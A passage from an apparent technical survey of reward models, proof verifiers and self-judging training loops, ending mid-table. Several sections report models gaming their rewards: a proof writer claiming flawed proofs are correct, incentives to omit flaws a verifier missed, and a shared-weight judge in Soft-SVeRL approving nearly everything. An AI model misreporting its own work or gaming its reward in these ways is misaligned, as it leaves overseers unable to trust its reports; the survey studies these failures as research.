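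DeepSeek's remedy was to have experts score the verifier's analyses as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. Reinforcement learning on these scores produced a *meta-verifier*, which reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and rates the analysis. Its rating then multiplies the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

In the example, the only reported flaw does not exist, so R_meta is 0 and the analysis earns nothing.

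The instructions limit the meta-verifier to checking the flaws that the verifier reported, so only R_score can penalize a missed flaw. The meta-verifier rates the analysis 0 if none of the reported flaws is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, the rating is 1, or 0.5 when the analysis is inaccurately worded or its score does not fit the flaws. An analysis that reports no flaws counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors.

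For a proof with one minor flaw, which an expert scored 0.5, the rewards are:

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the real flaw and invents another | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the meta-verifier would favor lenient analyses, because its rules never count praise as an error. In meta-rewarding, the meta-judge's bias toward high scores made the judge more lenient, because the meta-judge's labels had no outside standard. Here the expert's score is that standard, so a verifier that approves a bad proof loses reward even if its analysis reads well. The meta-verifier also learned from experts what a good analysis is.

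After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. Because the verifier was trained to raise these ratings, some of the increase could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Greater leniency alone is unlikely to explain the increase, since a more lenient verifier would probably have scored proofs less accurately. The result still suggests that meta-verification made the verifier's analyses more trustworthy without making its scores more accurate.

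### Rewarding the proof writer for admitting errors

The verifier's score could serve directly as the reward for a proof writer. But when Shao and colleagues asked the writer to assess its own proof in the same output, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The writer produces a proof, then an analysis and a score in the verifier's format, and earns

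R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z), where R_Z = R_score · R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score measures how close the writer's own score comes to the verifier's, and R_meta rates the analysis that the writer gives of its own proof. The main cases are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no flaws | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, with invented flaws | 0.76 |
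| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real flaws | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no flaws | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with the real flaws | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no flaws | 0 |

If the writer produces a worthless proof, it gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting that and zero for calling the proof perfect. It can do better by finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes, which raises both parts of the reward.

The weights also keep honest self-assessment from replacing good proofs. A proof scored 0.5 earns at least 0.38 even with a useless self-assessment, which is more than any worthless proof can earn. With equal weights, a worthless proof with an honest self-assessment would earn 0.5, while a half-correct proof with a useless one would earn only 0.25, so the writer might learn to produce worthless proofs and describe them honestly.

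The reward does not train the writer to express degrees of doubt. Suppose the writer's proof has a 60% chance of being correct and would otherwise score 0. Claiming a perfect score earns an average of 0.144 for the self-assessment, while claiming 0 earns an average of at most 0.096. The writer's best choice is therefore to claim a perfect score, the same as if the chance were 99%.

The writer's honesty is also measured by its agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a minor flaw and gives the proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0.5 gets a reward of at most 0.88, but it would get 1 if it didn't mention the flaw. Training therefore rewards honest self-assessment only as far as the verifier is accurate, and the verifier has to improve as the writer's mistakes become subtler.

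### Labeling new proofs without experts

DeepSeek alternated between training the verifier and training the proof writer. In each iteration, it trained the verifier first, then started the proof writer from the verifier's weights. From the second iteration on, it started the new verifier from a model that it had fine-tuned on selected outputs to combine both abilities. URPO instead trains both roles in the same batch.

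As the writer improves, it produces flawed proofs that the verifier may accept on a single reading. These are the most useful proofs for further training, but also the slowest for experts to score. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that uses many readings:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the model performs m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
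3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the label is 1. In all other cases, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

The paper gives no values for n, m and k, so this example uses 8, 5 and 2. Of the eight analyses, five report no errors and score the proof 1, one scores it 0.5, and two score it 0 because a step assumes what the proof is meant to show. Meta-verification rejects the 0.5 analysis by three votes to two and confirms the two analyses that gave a 0, one by four votes to one and the other by five to none. The lowest score therefore has the two valid analyses it needs, and the proof is labeled 0, although a majority vote among the eight scores would have labeled it 1. If meta-verification had confirmed only one of the two, the proof would have been discarded or sent to an expert.

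The method relies on reported flaws being easier to check than to find. Repeated attempts make up for the verifier's low chance of finding a subtle flaw. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, at least two of eight attempts will find it 50% of the time, and at least two of 16 will find it 86% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with errors that the verifier never detects. A proof with only such errors gets the label 1, and the next training round teaches the verifier to accept it.

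In the last two training iterations, these labels replaced human annotation entirely, with the system applying the experts' standard to its own output. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but give no figures.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few objections should outweigh many approvals. On 300 proofs with human grades, adding more checks barely improved the results of a majority vote, but kept improving the results of a rule that rejects a proof if any check finds an error. This rule is stricter than DeepSeek's because it has no meta-verifier to filter out false objections.

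They also examined proofs that the human graders had marked correct but a model had rejected. In 8 of 10 such cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 9 of 20 for GPT-5, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. A verifier trained on such grades loses reward when it finds a real error, so expert scores also limit how good the verifier can become. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded, so filtering out invented flaws seems to matter most for weaker judges.

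### Which results experts graded

Some of the evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from its own verifier. The model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. The final verifier graded every proof by majority vote over eight analyses. This comparison favors DeepSeekMath-V2 because its proof generator was trained to satisfy successive versions of this verifier, and the other two models were not. The majority vote may also have missed subtle errors.

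The same verifier graded the proofs in a test of self-correction on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The writer's proofs scored higher when it could revise them up to seven times, and the proofs it rated best scored well above the average for its proofs. This shows that the writer's assessments agree with the verifier's, which training rewarded, but it doesn't show that either set of assessments is correct.

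Experts graded the competition results, which date from November 2025. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), with partial credit on a fifth. Both scores reached gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant.

These scores required a very large search. For each problem, the model kept a pool of proofs, starting with 64, and analyzed each proof 64 times. In each of up to 16 rounds, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote one revision per pair, for 512 revisions. If every revision also received 64 analyses, a single problem could require more than half a million analyses. The search stopped early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

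The experts' grades are also a small outside test of the judging. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the unsolved problems the model had usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. These results are encouraging, but the three competitions have only 24 problems in total. Shao and colleagues also did not train a writer without the meta-verifier or without the reward for self-assessment, so the scores don't show how much either contributed.

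### Direct tests of meta-verification in 2026

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, made the missing comparison for the verifier. They started from a model with 35 billion parameters and trained it with GRPO on experts' annotations of university-level proofs. One version earned rewards only for correct verdicts, and another also for the quality of its analysis. On 94 held-out proofs, the results were:

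| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and analysis | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Rewarding the analysis helped the verifier reject more invalid proofs without accepting fewer valid ones, but the gain of 4.8 points amounts to fewer than five proofs.

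DeepSeek saw no gain in score accuracy from meta-verification, and the difference in results may come from what the two meta-verifiers check. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's, so it can penalize missed errors as well as invented ones. Having the expert's analysis also makes its task much easier, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time without special training. But this method requires an expert's analysis of every proof in the training set.

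The same paper shows that strong models still reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but it rejected only 55.1% with an analysis that matched the expert's. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

### The same idea outside mathematics

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to judges of ordinary responses, then used those judges to train an actor. Its judge earns a reward only if it picks the right response and its reasons match a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references from human reviewers' comments where these existed and otherwise from the known verdict. The table shows results for judges based on Qwen3-14B. The last column gives the average score over eight benchmarks for a Qwen3-8B actor trained with each judge. The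 actor scored 53.9 before this training.

| Judge | Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Share of these with wrong reasons | Actor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. Across two model sizes and three test sets, it increased the share of wrong reasons in five of six comparisons. Rewarding the reasons as well reduced that share in all six. Methods such as J1, which reward only the verdict, may therefore have the same problem.

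The effect on the actor is harder to interpret. Its average score was 2.3 points higher with the judge trained on reasons than with the verdict-only judge, and the gap was 2.1 points with a smaller pair of judges. But the actor's improvement over its starting point came entirely from three benchmarks of general conversation. On the other five, which cover math, science, coding and following precise instructions, its average fell from 57.8 before training to 57.0 with the judge trained on reasons and 55.8 with the verdict-only judge.

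Lai and colleagues also found that, on HelpSteer3, the actor's average correlated much more strongly with how often the judge gave correct verdicts for correct reasons (0.95) than with the judge's accuracy (0.37). This could help explain why equally accurate judges had produced such different actors in earlier studies. But the correlations are based on only a handful of judges, several of which were versions of the same two models. The standard for good reasons also comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references, compared the judges' reasons with them, and had the lowest rate of wrong reasons itself.

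A model that checks the reasons is much more accurate when it has a reference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Without a reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% of them correctly and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models compared the main arguments with those in a human critique, the figures rose to 92% and 86%. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no reference either, but it was trained on experts' ratings. Whether a step in a proof is wrong is also a more definite question than whether a critique of a letter names its main weakness.

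Training with that project's judge also produced a better actor. Averaged over four model judges, the actor won 52% of comparisons on the newer version of Arena-Hard with rewards based on human critiques, while an actor trained with a verdict-only judge won 39%. The first actor's responses were shorter, so length does not explain its higher win rate.

In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the two rewards should be multiplied. Their verifier decides whether an image matches a description and, if not, draws a box around the error. A simple formula measures how well the box overlaps the correct one, so no second model has to assess the explanation. When the rewards are multiplied, a well-placed box gets no reward if the verdict is wrong, so a weak verifier has little chance to learn to locate errors. Training on verdicts and boxes as separate tasks raised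 overall accuracy from 66.1% to 66.8% with one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% with another. These gains are small, though the paper calls them substantial. Separate rewards would also be risky in DeepSeek's design, because its meta-verifier gives full marks to any analysis that reports no flaws.

### How later models used the method

DeepSeek soon used the method in a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that the model's Speciale variant, which adopted techniques from DeepSeekMath-V2, reached the gold-medal thresholds of IMO 2025 and CMO 2025.

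Outside groups have found the full procedure hard to repeat. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out that DeepSeek released neither its training data nor its reward functions, and that the procedure needs human judgments at several stages. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, without removing the incorrect ones. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the verifier with a small open-weight model that scored proofs from 0 to 7, using a grading scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each problem. This method needs no meta-verifier, but the quality of the reward depends on a stronger model's account of what a correct proof must contain.

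DeepSeek has since extended joint training to tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing separate reward models with the actor, which judges responses using rubrics and improves its judging through reinforcement learning. According to the description, this design produces robust scores with few human annotations. The description includes no figures for the judge's accuracy and no mention of a meta-verifier.

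## Whether learning to judge improves answering, and the reverse (2026)

URPO and SPARK trained one model in both roles at once, which makes it hard to tell how training in one role affects the other. A cleaner test is to train a model in only one role and then measure both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Multi-Agent Evolve, did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model only to solve math problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The judging copy was never rewarded for solving a problem, but it became about as accurate at solving them as the copy trained to do so.

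### A thousand steps of solving or of judging

Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a public set of math problems with reference answers. In each step of the solving run, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program rewarded those with the correct final answer. The judging run used the same kind of solutions as material for exercises:

1. The current model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and the program marks all 1,024 as right or wrong.
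2. Solutions drop out if they are malformed, too long or lack a single final answer. Problems with no correct solution drop out entirely.
3. From the rest, the procedure picks 128 solutions to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model writes eight judgments of each one. A judgment earns a reward if its verdict matches the program's mark.

The equal split of correct and wrong answers keeps the model from earning high rewards by always giving the same verdict. If the model solved only 20% of the problems, always judging "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time on an unselected batch, but only half the time on a balanced one. Judgments are scored against a checkable answer, as in SPARK, and the exercises change as the model's mistakes change.

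The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks and the average length of a solution in tokens:

| Model | Accuracy, solving only | Accuracy, judging only | Tokens, solving only | Tokens, judging only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

At 7 billion parameters, the judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens as the model trained to solve problems. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to check its work only when something was wrong. But these results leave out the untrained models, so the difference may have arisen because practice in solving made solutions longer, rather than because practice in judging made them shorter.

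Without that baseline, it is also unclear how much either kind of training added. A smaller experiment includes the untrained 1.5B model, scored on the most common of its several answers. On three of four benchmarks, solving-only training raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.0 points and judging-only training by 1.9 to 3.4. At this size, judging-only training matched solving-only training, but solving-only training had added little.

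Equal numbers of steps do not mean equal computation either. Each judging step produces 1,024 solutions and then 1,024 judgments, twice as many outputs as a solving step. *FABSVer* (2026) notes that judging every solution m times multiplies the number of outputs by 1 + m, and it avoids the extra outputs by having the model write each solution and its verdict together.

### Whether learning to solve teaches judging

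Chen and colleagues also claim that the transfer runs only one way, so that learning to solve does not teach a model to judge. Their training curves for the 1.5B model, which judged its own solutions, fit this claim. For all three sizes, they tested how accurately the models judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model | Untrained | Solving only | Judging only |
|---|---|---|---|
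| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

The 7B result contradicts the claim. Practice in solving improved judging by only 0.7 points less than practice in judging did. One possible reason is that the 7B model already knew how to judge and mainly lacked mathematical ability, which either kind of training could improve. The untrained 1.5B model scored below 50%, so it may have had to learn how to judge. The change goes from slightly positive to negative to clearly positive across only three models, so any trend with size is a guess.

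Other studies mostly find that training a model to solve problems does little for its judging or harms it. *Guided Verifier* (2026), which works with images, found that judging did not improve steadily as reinforcement learning improved reasoning. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), training a 7-billion-parameter image model only on answers lowered its average on two judging benchmarks from 62.0 to 57.2.

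The effect may depend on whether the model judges only a final answer or a full chain of reasoning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared models specialized in different fields. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging a bare final answer, but they tended to be worse at judging a full chain of reasoning (a correlation of −0.53). A good solver can check a bare answer by solving the problem again, whereas finding a bad step in someone else's argument takes a different skill. However, a correlation across specialized models doesn't show that the training caused the difference.

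Models sometimes learn to judge before they learn to answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open-weight models, using plain sentences and no practice questions. The models could tell whether a stated fact was correct, which takes only a yes or no, before they could produce the right name themselves. They also retained this ability better than recall during later training on unrelated facts. But when the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one as correct, so learning to answer had not fully updated their judging.

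### Mixed, staged and alternating schedules

If solving and judging each teach a model something useful, training it on both might work better than training it on either alone. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained one model to solve and to verify, using ordinary next-token prediction. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to combine the roles in reinforcement learning, each for 1,000 steps in total. The mixed schedule trains both roles in every step. The staged schedule has 400 steps of judging followed by 600 of solving. The alternating schedule interrupts solving every few steps for a round of judging, using the solutions the model has just written. DeepSeekMath-V2 also alternated between the roles, but in whole training runs.

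Alternating scored higher than the other two at every size. It averaged 22.7% at 1.5 billion parameters, 29.4% at 3 billion and 40.3% at 7 billion, while mixing averaged 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. However, judging alone had reached 29.5% at 3 billion, so the combination added nothing at that size.

The ranking at 7 billion parameters also depends heavily on three contests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 and 2025, which make up half of the average but have only about 100 problems between them. The other three benchmarks, Minerva, OlympiadBench and MATH500, are much larger. Separate averages for the two groups give a different picture:

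| Training of the 7B model | All six | Three small contests | Three larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 38.9% | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Judging only | 38.4% | 30.3% | 46.6% |
| Mixed | 37.2% | 28.3% | 46.2% |
| Judging first | 38.7% | 31.1% | 46.3% |
| Alternating | 40.3% | 34.7% | 46.0% |

On the larger benchmarks, all four runs with judging practice beat training on solving alone and scored within 0.6 points of one another. The evidence that judging practice helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular schedule is best.

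Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to judge solutions before training it to solve problems. The solutions it judged came from the model itself and a smaller one, and again half were right and half wrong. The researchers compared 145 steps of judging followed by 105 of solving with 250 steps of solving alone. In a mixed run, they replaced the judging stage with a blend of both tasks and kept the solving stage.

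| Training | Five math benchmarks | Tokens per math solution | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% |
| Mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% |

In math, the mixed start worked as well as judging first, and both clearly beat solving alone, although one contest accounts for half of the staged run's 3.7-point lead. On the other benchmarks, the mixed run did much worse than the staged run at coding and following instructions. Math solutions became shorter only in the runs that combined the two tasks. Training on judging alone barely changed their length, which weakens the argument that better judging is enough to make a solver concise.

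The image experiments in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* support the opposite order. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 70,000 questions with known answers, on 40,000 preference pairs, or on both. People or GPT models had labeled the pairs, so judgments here were checked against those preferences rather than against reference answers.

| Training | Average on 22 answering benchmarks | Average on two judging benchmarks |
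|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Answering only | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Judging only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Mixed | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Judging, then answering | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Answering, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Practice at judging improved the model's answers nearly as much as practice at answering did, as it had in math. Practicing answering first and judging second gave the best answers. The judging practice also more than restored the judging ability lost during answering practice, though the model still judged less well than one trained only on judging. The reverse order erased most of the gain in judging, which would be a serious drawback in a self-rewarding loop, where the model has to keep judging while it learns to answer.

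Mixing had the worst effect on answers both here and in the 7B math experiment. Duo and colleagues suggest that the two objectives pull the shared weights in different directions within the same phase. Chen and colleagues argue that solving dominates the updates in mixed training. Output length could be one cause, since their version of GRPO averages over tokens. If solutions ran to 4,000 tokens and judgments to 500, an even mix would give solutions eight-ninths of the tokens. A separate judging phase avoids this imbalance. Giving judgments more weight in mixed training would also avoid it, and would be a simple way to test the explanation.

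The schedule also determines how old the judging exercises are. *V₁* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write code and to judge pairs of solutions. Exercises made from the model's current solutions worked better on every benchmark than exercises the base model had written before training. The trained models used their judging to choose among solutions during testing, so the result could reflect better judging rather than better code.

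Mixing helped in *Critique-Coder* (2025), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on both coding problems and critiques of code. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 2.4 points more than when trained on coding problems alone. Training only on critiques did worse than training only on coding problems. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between the training, where the model wrote critiques, and the test, where it had to write programs.

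### Why practice in judging might improve answers

The simplest explanation is that judging a math answer often involves solving the problem. The notation in *Learning to Self-Verify* suggests that the judge is given the problem and the final answer without the reasoning. If so, the obvious way to judge the answer is to solve the problem and compare answers, and the "judging" run would in effect train the model to solve problems. Duo and colleagues' judge read a written solution, so this explanation fits their results less well. Training one judge on final answers alone and another on full solutions would show how much this difference matters.

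Chen and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the model learns to notice its own errors while solving. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue. The judge-trained model reached the right answer much more often than the untrained one, and the solving-trained model only slightly more often. This is good evidence that the judge-trained model can recover from errors, though inserted mistakes may be easier to notice than ones that come from the model's own misunderstanding.

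Duo and colleagues propose that the model learns to drop bad approaches before writing them out. As evidence, they counted words such as "but", "however" and "wait", which became rarer during the solving stage of the judge-first run. This decline could mean that the model makes fewer false starts, or only that it no longer writes them down.

Some of the improvement could come from something other than judging. Duo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers even when the rewards are spurious. As a control, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for thinking before it answered, in the required format. Its answering average rose from 53.7 to 54.0, compared with 56.4 after real judging practice. They attribute most of the remaining gain to better perception, because deciding which of two descriptions fits a picture requires looking closely at it. That explanation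 would not apply to math, where the corresponding control would be a run with randomly shuffled labels.

### Self-Trained Verification

In these experiments, judging practice changed the solver through shared weights. A trained judge can also help a separate solver by identifying what to fix, which requires more than a correct verdict. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained the judge's explanations without expert grading.

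Their method relies on the fact that errors are easier to find with a reference solution at hand. The same model, Qwen3-8B, plays teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a judgment, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. The loss is

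Loss = D(student, teacher) + λ · verdict loss

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of an additional reinforcement learning term for correct verdicts. Suppose that a solution overlooks the case n = 0. The student might approve it, but the teacher can see that the reference handles that case separately. Training then makes the student more likely to raise the objection when no reference is available. The label for a good judgment is thus the model's own judgment, made with better information.

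Wu and Raghunathan tested the judge by having it comment on a solver's attempts for up to 20 rounds of revision, on problems the solver got right less than 20% of the time. Final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts helped much less. They also tried a DeepSeekMath-V2-style reward for good explanations, which had little effect, but they used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's expert-trained meta-verifier.

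The judge's comments helped the solver more than the verdict alone did. In one experiment, the solver always received the correct verdict, and only the comments varied. An untrained judge's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only saying that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained judge's comments raised it by another 3.2 points.

Wu and Raghunathan then froze the judge and trained the solver to revise its work in response to comments, with a reward for a correct final answer. They began with a solver that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. The table combines the hard problems with others that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts:

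| Training of the solver | First attempt | After 20 rounds of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with its own comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained judge's comments | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The solver's first attempts improved by 7.5 points, even though they involved no judge. But training the solver on its own comments, without a specially trained judge, improved them by 6.1 points, so most of the gain came from practice in revising. The trained judge helped more when it was also used during the test, adding 3.9 points. In the other direction, ordinary reinforcement learning on solutions had made the solver only slightly better at judging its own work, which is a milder form of the asymmetry that Chen and colleagues describe.

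### The dependence on outside labels

Almost all of these gains depend on reference answers. In the math experiments, a program checked which verdicts were correct, and Wu and Raghunathan's teacher also needed reference solutions. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* used preference labels instead, but these also came from outside the model. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 30 billion but used only about a tenth of them for each token. Chen and colleagues list larger models and other fields as open questions.

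*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) rewards a model based on its own verdicts about whether responses meet a list of requirements. When the judge and the responder shared weights and there were no safeguards, the judge came to answer "yes" for nearly every requirement, because approving more responses raised the reward just as writing better ones did. Over 400 training steps, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by about 19 points, to well below where it had started.

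## Judges retrained as the responses change (May to October 2026)

The judge in *Soft-SVeRL* failed because training made it worse, but a judge that never changes can also fail. A fixed judge has learned to rank the responses in its training data, and an actor trained against it soon writes different ones. Once the actor's responses all meet every standard the judge can apply, they earn about the same score, and the actor has little left to learn from. Between May and October 2026, five projects tried to prevent this by retraining the judge, or the part of it that writes the rubrics, as the actor changed.

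Retraining the judge requires new labels, since nobody has ranked the new responses. The projects derived these labels from how the responses were produced, from older rankings, from the judge's own scores, or from agreement among the responses.

### How equal scores stop an actor from learning

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a July paper from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, explains the problem with a short derivation. Suppose an actor has K possible responses to a prompt. Let α_i be the share of its probability that falls on response i, and E_i the score of that response. The actor's expected score is then

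α₁E₁ + α₂E₂ + … + α_K E_K

If training moves a small probability δ from response j to response i, the expected score changes by δ · (E_i − E_j). The judge therefore affects the actor only through differences between scores. When two responses score 0.9 and 0.4, moving a probability of 0.01 from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one raises the expected score by 0.005. When both score 0.9, the same move leaves the expected score unchanged, even if a person would clearly prefer one of them.

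GRPO also makes near-ties risky, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1: 1.73 for the top response and −0.58 for the others. An outdated judge can therefore make a meaningless difference of 0.01 count as much as a real difference of 0.8.

### J-Zero's loop of challenger, solver and judge

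In August, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, described a loop that trains three models. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The solver is the actor in this report's terms. It and the challenger start as copies of one Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. The judge is a separate reward model that outputs a number without written reasoning. Each round has three stages:

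1. The challenger trains for five steps of GRPO. Its reward for a task is 1 minus the average score of the solver's answers, less a penalty if the task resembles others in the batch.
2. The challenger writes a large pool of new tasks. The loop keeps those on which the scores of the solver's answers vary most, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps of GRPO, with the judge's scores as rewards.
3. The judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers to held-out tasks, starting from its weights in the previous round.

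In stage 1, the challenger could earn high rewards by writing impossible tasks. The selection in stage 2 should remove these tasks, because the answers to them would all score low.

In stage 3, the judge minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which has the same form as DPO's:

Loss = −log σ( J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the task, y⁺ is the chosen answer, and y⁻ is the rejected one. The judge's raw score, J, replaces DPO's changes in log-probability.

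In both kinds of training pair, the way the pair is built determines which answer is preferred. In one kind, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the solver's answer is preferred because the solver has been trained to answer tasks, while the challenger has only been trained to write hard ones.

For the other kind of pair, the challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer becomes the chosen one, and the solver's direct answer the rejected one. For example, the challenger split a request for a family's week in Paris into transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and formatting. The approach comes from iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal for having a weak model answer hard questions well by solving easier parts. Chu and colleagues included these pairs because comparisons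 with the challenger never show the judge anything better than the solver's current answers.

### Whether the assumed orders hold

Neither order is certain, so Chu and colleagues tested both with an outside model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In every round of the 4-billion-parameter run, they had Claude compare the two answers in each training pair in both orders, and they left out ties.

Claude preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's in 87.9% of first-round pairs. The share later fell to about 66%, which Chu and colleagues attribute to harder tasks that neither model answers well.

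The subtask pairs were mostly in the wrong order at first. Claude preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of the first round's pairs and in fewer than half until the fourth round, but the share later reached roughly 70% to 80%. Chu and colleagues' explanation is that splitting a task helps only if the solver can handle the parts. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so only about 55% of its labels in the first round agreed with Claude.

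These early errors seem to have done little lasting harm. The solver ended up with better scores in a run that used only subtask pairs than in one that used only the other kind. Each round trains the judge on only about 512 pairs, so the first rounds may have changed it too little to matter.

Chu and colleagues also require that the labels not depend on the judge's own signals. The solver-over-challenger pairs only partly meet this requirement, because the solver learned to answer by maximizing the judge's scores. If the judge overrates confident answers, the solver learns to give more confident answers, the loop labels them as better than the challenger's, and the judge learns to score confident answers even higher. Claude agreed with most of these labels, which suggests that this was not the main effect, but the problem could still have affected the third of pairs on which Claude disagreed.

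Better evidence comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge. Over the ten rounds, the judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain came from the hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while accuracy on the easy pairs, in which the better response has the more elaborate style, fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. If the judge had mainly learned to reward its solver's polish, accuracy would have fallen on the hard pairs and risen on the easy ones.

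### What retraining the judge added

*J-Zero* compares the loop with two others that also start without tasks or answers from people. R-Zero rewards the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on, and G-Zero trains on pairs made with the challenger's hints and has no judge. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks with checkable results, mostly in math and reasoning, and three open-ended ones.

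| Training | 4B: checkable | 4B: open-ended | 8B: checkable | 8B: open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
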